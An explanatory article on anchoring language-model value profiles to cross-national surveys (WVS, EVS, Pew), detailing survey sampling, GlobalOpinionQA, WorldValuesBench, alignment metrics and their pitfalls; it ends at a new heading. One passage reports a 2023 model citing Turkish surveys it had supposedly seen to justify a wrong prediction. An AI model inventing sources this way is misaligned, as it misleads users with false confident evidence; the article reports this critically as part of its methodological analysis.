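# Using the World Values Survey and other cross-national opinion surveys to anchor the value profiles of language models

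## The surveys and the idea of a value profile

A value profile describes what a person or group values. Researchers give profiles to language models, as text or as numbers, so that the models can answer as those people or on their behalf. Without a profile, a model answers questions about religion, marriage or immigration with the leanings it acquired in training. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that one Anthropic model's default answers were closest to the opinions of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. A profile can move a model from its default answers towards those of an individual, such as a Jordanian grandmother, or a whole population, such as Germans.

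A researcher who invents a value profile can't tell whether anyone like that exists, so many take the contents from large opinion surveys in which people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions. Most of this material comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), the European Values Study (EVS) and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. A value profile includes a person's beliefs in the prompt, whereas a demographic persona gives details such as country, age and schooling and leaves the model to guess what such a person believes.

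### Who runs the surveys and how they reach people

The WVS started in 1981 under Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and grew out of the EVS. A non-profit association coordinates it, with a legal seat in Sweden, a secretariat in Vienna and a data archive in Madrid, according to the World Values Survey. In each country, an academic principal investigator is responsible for the survey and a professional polling organisation does the fieldwork. A new round, or wave, comes about every five years. Work on language models mostly uses wave 7, which covers 66 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022, with some late additions; wave 8 began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*.

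The World Values Survey designed wave 7 to represent everyone in each country aged 18 or over who had lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. This excludes people in prisons, barracks and care homes. National teams draw a probability sample, which means they select people at random and every resident has a known chance of selection. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries of under two million and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. The effective sample size is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. Teams usually need more interviews than that because they interview clusters of nearby households, and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

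According to the World Values Survey sample design, Gallup Korea, for example, aimed for 1,200 adults in South Korea, divided the country into eight regions and sampled within them in two stages. It left out Jeju Island on the grounds that less than 1 percent of the population lives there. In most wave 7 interviews, the interviewer met the respondent face to face and recorded the answers on paper or on a computer. Exceptions included Canada, where respondents filled in a web questionnaire, and the United States, where they answered online or by telephone. Both countries matter a good deal to work on language models.

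The EVS runs on a slower cycle, repeated every nine years since 1981, according to the European Values Study's *EVS Trend File 1981-2017* (2022). Its early waves allowed quotas, which have interviewers find set numbers of people in groups such as young men or older women. Since 2008 it has accepted only probability samples, according to the European Values Study's *EVS Methodology*. In 2017 the two programmes split the work, with EVS teams covering Europe and WVS teams the rest of the world, and both questionnaires included a common core of questions. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German social science archive that looks after the EVS files, combines the results into one file with 156,658 respondents and 231 variables. Ten countries, including Germany and Russia, ran both surveys.

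Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation in the United States, runs its surveys more centrally. According to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys*, its staff choose the topics, countries, questions and sample design, and hire local firms to help carry the survey out. The Global Attitudes surveys lean towards politics and world affairs, and their questions change from year to year, whereas the WVS and EVS repeat many of theirs for decades. Pew is therefore the better source for opinion on current events, while the WVS and EVS are better for values that change slowly.

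About two-thirds of Pew Research Center's international polls have been face to face, and its *Survey Mode and Sample Design* describes how Pew chooses whom to interview. Pew first picks large areas at random, then smaller ones inside them, down to a city block or a village. The interviewer then either visits addresses from a register or walks a route and stops at regular intervals, such as every fifth home. Inside the home, the interviewer picks one adult at random, including adults who are out, and usually tries up to three times to complete the interview. Telephone surveys use randomly generated numbers instead.

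The Canadian survey shows roughly how precise the result is. Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 1,024 adults by telephone between February and April 2025, in English or French, everywhere except the three northern territories. It reports a design effect of 1.36, the factor by which uneven selection and weighting inflate the sampling variance. The interviews are therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 753 people (1,024 divided by 1.36), which has the margin of error Pew reports, 3.6 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between a model's answers and the Canadian figures is not clear evidence that the model is wrong.

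### One question, from the interview to the percentage

Early in the WVS interview, respondents rate how important various things are in their lives, including religion. They choose between "very important, rather important, not very important or not important at all", in the wording reproduced in Our World in Data's *Very important in life* (2025). Religion is question 6, so the answer is recorded as a number in column Q6. The table below gives the counts from the national files for the United States (World Values Survey, 2024), Germany (World Values Survey, 2023) and Jordan (World Values Survey, 2023).

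| Importance of religion | Code | United States, 2017 | Germany, 2017–2018 | Jordan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 1 | 859 (33.1%) | 212 (13.9%) | 1,148 (95.4%) |
| Rather important | 2 | 616 (23.7%) | 376 (24.6%) | 43 (3.6%) |
| Not very important | 3 | 589 (22.7%) | 538 (35.2%) | 10 (0.8%) |
| Not at all important | 4 | 516 (19.9%) | 396 (25.9%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Don't know | −1 | 0 | 3 (0.2%) | 0 |
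| No answer | −2 | 16 (0.6%) | 3 (0.2%) | 0 |

The codes are labels, and averaging a column without checking them will give wrong results. The WVS files mark missing answers with negative numbers, while the 2017 web questionnaire of the European Values Study codes "I don't know" as 8 and a refusal as 9. Scales can also run in opposite directions. In Q6, 1 is the most religious answer, but in Q164, on the importance of God, the scale runs from 1 for "not at all important" up to 10.

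These are also unweighted counts of people in a file, not national percentages. A survey weight is a number that makes a respondent count for somewhat more or less than one person, so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. To get a national percentage, analysts add up the weights of everyone who chose an option and divide by the total weight of everyone who answered.

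Weighting can noticeably change a survey result. In the unweighted American file, 57 percent of respondents called religion very or rather important. Our World in Data's *Religion has become less important in some English-speaking countries* gives 61 percent for the same wave. Excluding the 16 people who gave no answer changes the raw figure by less than half a percentage point, so the weights probably account for most of the gap. The chart also dates the figure to 2022, the last year of the wave, although the American interviews took place in April and May 2017.

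Most readers stop at the published percentages, but researchers who build profiles often want the microdata, the file with one row per respondent. An imaginary row might have the United States in the country column, 2 in Q6, 8 in Q164, a weight of 1.3, and a couple of hundred more codes for the same person's views on trust, corruption, abortion and democracy. Unlike the percentages, the rows show which answers go together. In the unweighted American data, 19.9 percent called religion not at all important, and 15.7 percent gave the importance of God the lowest score. From those two figures alone, the share who did both could be anywhere from zero to 15.7 percent of the sample, but with the rows a researcher can count them. Statisticians call the full record of such combinations the joint distribution. Anyone who wants a profile of a believable individual needs it, because a person assembled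 from separate national percentages could easily hold views that hardly anyone combines.

The WVS microdata are free for research, but researchers may not redistribute the files. The World Values Survey record lists the licence as "No commercial usage".

### What researchers do with the answers

To put a survey answer into a profile, researchers turn its code back into words. The imagined American's 2 in Q6 becomes a value statement such as "Religion is rather important in my life", and the other answers in the row become similar statements. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, did this for 253 questions and 93,279 WVS respondents, producing an average of 242 statements per respondent. A profile of a group might instead give the model a percentage ("61 percent of Americans call religion very or rather important"),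 or a few numbers that summarize a whole country.

The surveys can supply training data as well as the contents of profiles, and Jiang and colleagues used the same rows for both. In their main test, they showed a model between 50 and 200 of a person's statements and asked it to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. They then used the rows to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. Each training example pairs some of a respondent's statements with the same respondent's real answer to another question, and training adjusts the model to produce that answer more reliably. The trained model learns general patterns about which values go together and applies them to people who were not in the training data.

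Durmus and colleagues used surveys to measure whose opinions a model's answers resemble. They put WVS and Pew questions to the model, recorded the probability it gave to each answer option, and compared those probabilities with the share of each country's respondents who had chosen the option. This comparison doesn't require a value profile, and it can be made with or without instructing the model to answer like someone from a given country.

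Using the same survey answers both to shape a model and to test it causes problems. A model that has a respondent's view of religion in its prompt or training data can match that view by copying it, so a high score doesn't show that the model understands the person. This is why Jiang and colleagues kept the 39 test questions out of the profile and kept 800 people out of the training data entirely. National percentages need the same care, because a model's agreement with the German figures is uninformative if a researcher has already given it those figures.

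### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The best-known summary of countries' values in a few numbers is a chart by Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel, which places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Researchers have used the chart to describe a country's values to a model and to compare a model's values with those of different countries.

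The two axes are built from ten survey measures. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, gives the wording of the five behind the first axis: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and an autonomy index. The index is based on which qualities respondents say children should learn at home, and it sets obedience and religious faith against independence and determination. The other five measures are happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality can be justified, and post-materialism, which records whether people put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices. The ten do not include the separate question on the importance of religion,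 Q6.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, go through the construction in a form that others can repeat. They average each measure within each country and keep the 88 countries that have all ten. Next they standardise the averages: for each measure they subtract the mean across countries and divide by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale counts for no more than a four-point one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores on which the countries differ most, and after it a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Each country now has two scores, PC1 and PC2, in place of ten. A last step puts them on the scale of the published map:

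x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Countries further right on the chart score higher on self-expression values, and those further up score higher on secular-rational values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), a country high on the chart gives organised religion a small role, and one far to the right leaves individuals free to plan their lives without much regard to obligations to kin. Because the standardised scores average zero, the average country lands at (0.38, −0.01), which serves as a reference point.

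Researchers can place a language model on the same chart by asking it the ten questions and putting its answers through the same calculation as a country's. Using a neutral prompt, Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, at (3.66, 0.18). That is more than three units to the right of the average country and at almost the same height, so the model's answers were far more self-expressive than average and barely more secular.

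Two countries can share a position on the two axes and still disagree on several of the ten questions, since a lower score on trust can offset a higher one on petitions. According to the WVS account that KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, reproduces, the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the differences between countries on the ten measures. The WVS association makes a stronger claim, that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. But the ten measures are a small part of a questionnaire with some 250 questions about values, so a country that looks typical on the ten may be unusual on the rest.

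The 70 percent figure also applies only to national averages. In the American file of the World Values Survey (2024), 408 people rated the importance of God 1, and many others rated it 8 or 9. All of these answers are averaged together, so the United States appears as a single dot.

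## National answer distributions as an anchor: GlobalOpinionQA

A national answer distribution gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each option of a survey question. It shows the disagreement within a country that a single point on the Inglehart-Welzel map averages out, but it covers only one question at a time. Many researchers take these distributions from GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset that Durmus and colleagues built for their 2023 study.

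### What the dataset contains

GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. Because 86 percent of the questions come from Pew, an average over the whole dataset mostly reflects Pew's questions. When Durmus and colleagues had their language model sort the questions by topic, most went into "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries". A high average score therefore shows mainly that a model matches a country's answers about governments, foreign powers and public affairs. It is weaker evidence of a match on religion or family life.

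Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists four columns: the question, the answer options, the source, and the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. The dataset has no rows for individual people and no columns for the survey year or the number of people interviewed, so someone working from the file alone can't tell how old a percentage is or work out its margin of error. The paper's formula for these percentages divides the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered the question, and does not include survey weights.

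Most countries have answers to only a small share of the questions, because Pew changes both its questions and its countries from year to year. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which tests a method of predicting national opinion, uses a processed version of the dataset with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. That version has answers for 28,763 of the 273,528 possible country-question pairs, or about one in ten, and the average question has answers from 14 countries. Two countries' average scores can therefore be based on largely different questions, and a gap between them may be due as much to the questions as to the model.

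### Turning two sets of percentages into one score

To compare a model with a country, Durmus and colleagues needed a number for how alike two distributions are. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the model's probabilities P and the country's shares Q. The first step is to average them, option by option, into a midpoint M. The next is to measure how far P and Q each lie from M, using a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). The distance D is the square root of the average of those two results:

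M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = sum over options of P × log₂(P / M)

D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The similarity between a model and a country is 1 − D, averaged over the questions.

One of the paper's example questions asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of US respondents chose it. If we ignore "don't know", leaving two options, the midpoint between these figures is 21.3 percent. The model's divergence from the midpoint is 0.267 and the American one is 0.145. The average of the two divergences is 0.206, and the similarity is one minus the square root of that average (0.454), or about 0.55.

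The same calculation gives the other figures below. The last column replaces the model with a baseline that assigns 50 percent to each option for every country.

| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model | Similarity to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The American and Russian answers have a similarity of 0.63, so on this question each country is closer to the other than to the model. The model scores badly because it put nearly all its probability on one answer while people in all three countries were divided. Durmus and colleagues saw this on other questions too, and point out that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly than models without that training. The even split scores well because it matches any country whose people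 disagree, whatever they disagree about, and this matters for newer models.

Small choices in the calculation change the score a good deal. Using natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones raises the similarity to Russia from 0.22 to 0.35. Leaving out the square root gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and one minus the divergence is 0.40. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they used. The score also depends on which questions are included. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) scores models on 969 of the questions and 15 countries, including one country with only 42 eligible questions, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of other GlobalOpinionQA studies. The distance also ignores the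 order of the options, so "agree" counts as no closer to "agree strongly" than to "disagree strongly".

### The three experiments of 2023

Durmus and colleagues put the questions to an Anthropic model trained mostly on English text. Most of the human feedback used to make it helpful came from people in North America. Each prompt ended just before the letter of the chosen option, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Their main conclusions held when they shuffled the options.

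In the first experiment, which used the plain question, the model showed the mostly Western leanings already described.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. On average the answers moved towards the named country, so that a prompt about Russia or China produced answers closest to Russian or Chinese opinion. Some answers were still far off. The best-known example is a Pew question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, which about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans called unacceptable. Asked the plain question, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent and favoured "depends on the situation". Asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9 percent, so its estimate went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. The same prompt gave "morally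 acceptable" 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it.

The model's written explanation cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which is plausible but describes only a minority of the Russians Pew interviewed. The model made a similar error on a question about free markets. It chose "mostly disagree" when asked how someone from Turkey would respond to the claim that most people are better off in a free market economy, and it cited surveys of Turkish citizens that it had supposedly seen. Most Turkish respondents had agreed with the claim. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little material from some countries and picked up superficial associations. This is a problem for anyone who uses a country's name as a stand-in for a value profile, because the explanations sound equally confident whether or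 not the survey supports them.

The third experiment left out the country and asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, which the model translated itself. This did not bring the answers closest to those of people who speak the language. Questions in Russian, for example, still produced answers nearer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. Among Turkish respondents, 57 percent said the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. The model's answer matched that majority when the prompt named Turkey in English, but favored free speech when the question was in Turkish.

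### How the wording of the request changes the result

These results describe one model from 2023. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 101 questions from wave 7 of the WVS and 13 combinations of a language and a country, such as Arabic in Jordan, Hindi in India and French in Canada. They framed each question in four ways. One was the question alone in the local language. The other three added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?", adapted to each country and language.

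The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer to the plain English question and the country's weighted WVS answers, then subtracted the gap measured with the new framing. A positive result means the framing brought the answer closer to the survey. For questions with ordered options, the gap is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale to match the survey, divided by the length of the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1.

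| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, and for Claude it worked as well as role-play. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with prediction than with role-play in all 13 combinations, Qwen in 11 and Claude in 7. A researcher who wants national opinion from a model should probably ask for a prediction, as Durmus and colleagues did. Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.4, but it gave usable answers to only 79.0 percent of the prediction prompts, compared with 96.7 percent for GPT-5.4.

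The improvements are modest. GPT-5.4's average gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on the same scale, but much of that movement overshot the target or went in the wrong direction.

Part of the remaining gap, however, comes from the method of comparison. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer and compared it with a whole distribution, which no single answer can match when respondents disagree. On the importance of religion, for example, the best possible single answer for the United States in the raw WVS counts is "rather important", and it leaves a gap of 0.32. In Jordan, where 95 percent of respondents chose "very important", answering "very important" leaves a gap of only 0.02. Jordan was the combination with the largest gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and agreement among Jordanians may account for some of it.

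Wedgwood and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern across countries. The models did best where opinion clearly differs from that in English-speaking countries, as in Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They did worst on Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where the plain English answer was already a reasonable guess and the correction had to be small and specific. GPT-5.4 gained 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025 on these three. Qwen moved away from all three, where about 40 percent of its scorable answers got worse and a quarter improved.

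Topics followed the same pattern. Under the prediction framing, GPT-5.4 and Qwen both gained 0.187 on religion and science, while Qwen lost 0.014 on democracy and governance and 0.022 on trust and institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in institutions in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the unusually high trust in China. A model may accurately predict how religious Jordanians are but not how much they trust their courts, so a user who checks only a few answers about religion will overestimate its accuracy on other topics.

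Models built for particular languages did not do better. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three small ones on the prediction framing. Jais, an Arabic model, scored −0.022 on the Arabic-speaking countries, where the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. YandexGPT scored 0.010 on Russia, against 0.081 for GPT-5.4. Airavata, a Hindi model, came closest to the larger models, scoring 0.031 on India against 0.032 for Claude and 0.108 for Gemini.

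### Asking for percentages, in more languages

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, avoided the single-answer problem by having each model write out a percentage for every option. They used 144 questions from wave 7, all 66 countries and territories, and eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Their score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, scored 0.897 on the United States and 0.895 on Chile, against 0.786 on Egypt and 0.788 on Myanmar. It did not match China especially well, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's, so a model's country of origin seems to matter less than one might guess.

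Liu and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards ten countries. In one version, they told each model to answer as someone from the country. In another, they gave it the country's real answer distributions for five other questions, and in a third they did neither. They ran each version in English and in the local language, using the translated questions from the WVS's own questionnaires. The table gives the average over the eight models for three of the countries.

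| Prompt | China | Vietnam | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, English | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.863 |
| Plain question, local language | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.864 |
| Answer as a member of the country, English | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| Answer as a member of the country, local language | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.873 |
| Five national distributions, English | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| Five national distributions, local language | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.876 |

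The fifth and sixth rows test national distributions as an anchor most directly. With everything in English, showing a model how Chinese respondents had answered five questions raised its score on the others from 0.812 to 0.860, twice the gain from telling it to answer as a Chinese person. For Vietnam, using Vietnamese alone helped about as much as showing the five distributions. No method raised the score for Uruguay much. Liu and colleagues suspect that Spanish leads a model towards an average of the Spanish-speaking countries. Uruguay's baseline score was also already fairly high.

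Across all models, countries and prompt types, using the local language improved the score in more than 82 percent of 240 cases. This contradicts the 2023 result and is hard to reconcile with the first column of the Wedgwood table, where language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages and chose countries that the WVS had surveyed in a single language. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer and, for this framing, compared it with the answers of everyone interviewed in that language, so Arabic answers had to match Egyptians, Jordanians and others at once. It seems safest to conclude that using the local language often improves a model's estimate of national percentages but is not a reliable way to bring out a country's views by itself.

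Liu and colleagues also compared the models with earlier waves of the survey, using 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7. For each model, they included only countries whose answers it matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. The models came closest to wave 7, the most recent, and the closeness of the match varied most between countries on the older waves. A model asked for Argentine opinion at the time of wave 5 may therefore lean towards more recent views, although the test did not include prompts that asked for a past year.

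### Why a high score may mean little

A score of 0.86 can be no better than an uninformed guess. In their follow-up, *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) calculated the score of an even split across the options of every WVS question. It scores 0.800 on the United States, 0.750 on Myanmar and 0.863 on Mongolia. Mongolian respondents' answers are spread unusually evenly over the options, so any flat distribution scores well there. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that had seen almost no Mongolian text, scored 0.888 on Mongolia, its second-highest score among the 66 countries and territories but only 0.025 above the even split.

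The 2025 study also compares models with a harder baseline, the worldwide average of human answers. Three of its eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, did not predict any country's answers better than this average did. The better models beat it in a few countries, such as Canada, but fell short in most others. These results are for plain questions in English, and steering would presumably help. Still, the comparison is easy to make, and few scores are informative without it.

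The follow-up also found that the percentages a model writes often differ from the probabilities it assigns when answering. The researchers asked three open models for percentages and separately recorded the probabilities behind a single answer, as Durmus and colleagues had done. When the prompt named a country, the two methods gave different most likely options on 37 percent of WVS questions, averaged over the three models. On a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (spread evenly), human answers averaged 0.77. On plain questions, the written percentages were flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were much more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

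This matters to anyone who wants to simulate people. A model might estimate quite well what percentage of Mongolians hold each view, yet give nearly the same answer each time a researcher asks it to respond as a different Mongolian. Checking its estimates wouldn't reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise, a weighted average of the two distributions:

balanced = w × answer probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

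They choose w so that the model's own most likely answer usually remains the most likely and the distribution stays close to the written percentages. Over six models and three collections of survey questions, including GlobalOpinionQA, the balanced version agreed with the model's actual top answer 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for the written percentages. However, it matched people's answers somewhat less closely. The total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to agree, rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. Under the balanced version, Mongolia fell 11 places in the ranking on average, while the United States stayed in the top two for every model.

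Changing the measure would not remove these problems. In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared how the Jensen-Shannon measure and their order-aware score rank countries, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 for the eight models. Both measures therefore mostly match a model to the same countries. The Jensen-Shannon distance favors a flat guess too, as the democracy question shows.

### What a national distribution can seed

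Researchers can use a national distribution as a target to check a simulated population against. If they simulate 1,000 Russians answering the question about democracy and the economy, about 831 should choose a strong economy. Researchers can also put the percentages in the prompt, either as background for questions that weren't in the survey, as in the test with five distributions, or as an instruction to produce answers in those proportions.

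Models do not follow such an instruction exactly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models the target percentages for questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had them draw 250 answers to each. The median error in total variation was 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures are excesses, presumably over the error that chance alone would produce. Training on this kind of task cut the error to 0.03. When the percentages are already known, however, a random number generator can sample from them exactly, so a model is only worth using for what the survey leaves out.

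A model can also match the national figure while being wrong about who holds which view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally sized groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the groups still gets the national figure of 50 percent right, but is wrong by 60 points about each group. GlobalOpinionQA does not break answers down by age, religion or region, so it would not reveal the error.

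National percentages also can't describe a coherent person, because they lack the joint distribution of answers across questions. Drawing each answer independently would treat a Russian's views on the economy and on sex outside marriage as unrelated, and over dozens of questions it would produce people whose religion has no bearing on their morals. Giving every simulated Russian the most common answer to each question avoids random combinations, but it makes them all identical, perhaps with a set of views that no real Russian holds. Pew's data may not supply the missing information either, because for many pairs of questions in GlobalOpinionQA there may be no respondent who answered both.

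## Predicting answers from demographic attributes: WorldValuesBench

GlobalOpinionQA describes each country as a single group. The WVS microdata also record each respondent's age, schooling, religion and other circumstances, so researchers can test whether a model can predict someone's answers from those details alone. If it can, a demographic persona is enough, and there is no need to find out what the person values. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turned wave 7 into a dataset for testing this, and several later studies reuse its questions or its test.

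### Turning the survey into a prediction task

In each WorldValuesBench example, the model gets a survey respondent's demographic details and a value question, and has to predict the number the respondent gave as an answer. One prompt describes a "Person X" who was interviewed in a Chinese city and had finished upper secondary school. The model has to predict how important this person said leisure time is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important).

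Zhao and colleagues drew 42 demographic questions from the background part of the survey and from the interview records, which include details such as the country and type of settlement. They took 239 value questions from the rest. They kept only questions whose answers have a natural order, and dropped those that make no sense without an earlier question or that apply only to some regions. They renumbered answer codes that were out of order, as in a question that codes "better off" as 1, "worse off" as 2 and "about the same" as 3.

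WorldValuesBench contains about 21.5 million examples from 93,278 respondents. The researchers put 70 percent of the respondents in a training set and 15 percent each in validation and test sets, so no one's answers appear in more than one set. Others have since used the data for training, including *CuMA* (2026), which trains small add-ons that adapt a model to different demographic groups.

WorldValuesBench counts "don't know" and "no answer" as missing. The average respondent still answers 230 of the 239 questions, so little data is lost overall. But a model gets no credit for predicting that someone has no opinion, and where many people decline to answer, the dataset describes only those who answered.

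### Why the order of the options matters

Because the answers are ordered, Zhao and colleagues measure errors with the Wasserstein-1 distance. They first rescale every question's answers to run from 0 to 1. For a question with K equally spaced options, the distance is then

W₁ = [ |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(K−1) − G(K−1)| ] / (K − 1)

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model.

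Suppose everyone answers 1 on a ten-point scale, so F is 1 at every step. If the model always answers 2, G is 0 at the first step and 1 at the other eight. F and G differ only at the first step, so the distance is 1/9, or about 0.11. If the model always answers 10, G is 0 at all nine steps and the distance is 9/9, or 1.

| The model always answers | Wasserstein-1 distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
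|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

The Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, is 1 in every row because the model and the people never choose the same option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for that order.

The metric assumes that all steps on a scale are equally large. It treats the move from "very important" to "rather important" as equal to the move from "not very important" to "not at all important", though people may not see them that way. A single step also counts as 0.33 on a four-point scale but only 0.11 on a ten-point one, so questions with short scales have more influence on an average over many questions.

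### The probe set and its unusual population

Running several models on the full test set of more than three million examples would be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues also made a small probe set of 36 questions, the first three from each of twelve topics. They sorted respondents into 48 groups by continent (six), urban or rural residence, and level of education (four). Two groups from rural Oceania had too few people, leaving 46. For each group and question they drew five answers at random, which gave 230 answers per question and 8,280 in total.

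Every group has the same weight, whatever its share of the world's population. Six of the 46 groups are from Oceania and supply 13 percent of the answers, although less than 1 percent of the world's people live there. Rural people with tertiary education count as much as urban people with secondary education. The "human distribution" in the probe set therefore doesn't represent any real population, and a model that matches it has not matched the opinion of the world or of any country.

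Five answers are also very few for judging a single group. If a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, the share of yes answers among five randomly chosen members will differ from one half by 0.19 on average. A model that predicted the group's opinion perfectly would therefore still appear to be off by 0.19 on average. Pooling all 230 answers, as Zhao and colleagues did for their main results, mostly removes the problem.

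### The first results

The researchers tested four models, all long since surpassed by newer ones. Each prompt gave a person's country, type of settlement and education, and asked for a short explanation and a rating. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to make up the demographic details themselves. The last column below gives the share of the 36 questions on which the distance was under 0.2. For the two simple baselines, that share is counted from the distances reported for each question.

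| Method | Mean distance without demographics | Mean distance with demographics | Questions under 0.2, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.14 | 75.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 72.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 11.1% |
| Even split over the options | 0.17 | – | 63.9% |
| Always the most common answer | 0.26 | – | 25.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna did much worse than an even split, and the demographic details made their answers slightly worse. GPT-3.5 scored 75.0 percent, which is less impressive given that an even split scores 63.9 percent. GPT-3.5 came closer than the even split on only 18 of the 36 questions.

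It did well where people largely agree. On the importance of family, its distance was 0.02, against 0.48 for the even split. It did worse than the even split on whether incomes should be more equal, where answers are spread along the scale, with a distance of 0.23 against 0.09.

Adding demographic details halved GPT-3.5's mean distance, but this may overstate how much they improved its predictions. The researchers sent the same prompt 230 times for each question when they left out demographics, but sent prompts about many different people when they included them. Varying the prompts tends to spread the answers out whether or not the model uses the details correctly. Because the main score pools all the answers, a model could also swap two groups' answers without losing points, just as it could with national percentages. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey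 Respondents* (2026) has a tighter design. It compares prompts for the same respondent and question that differ only in the demographic details, and scores subgroups as well as the whole sample.

### Predicting the most common answers in Singapore

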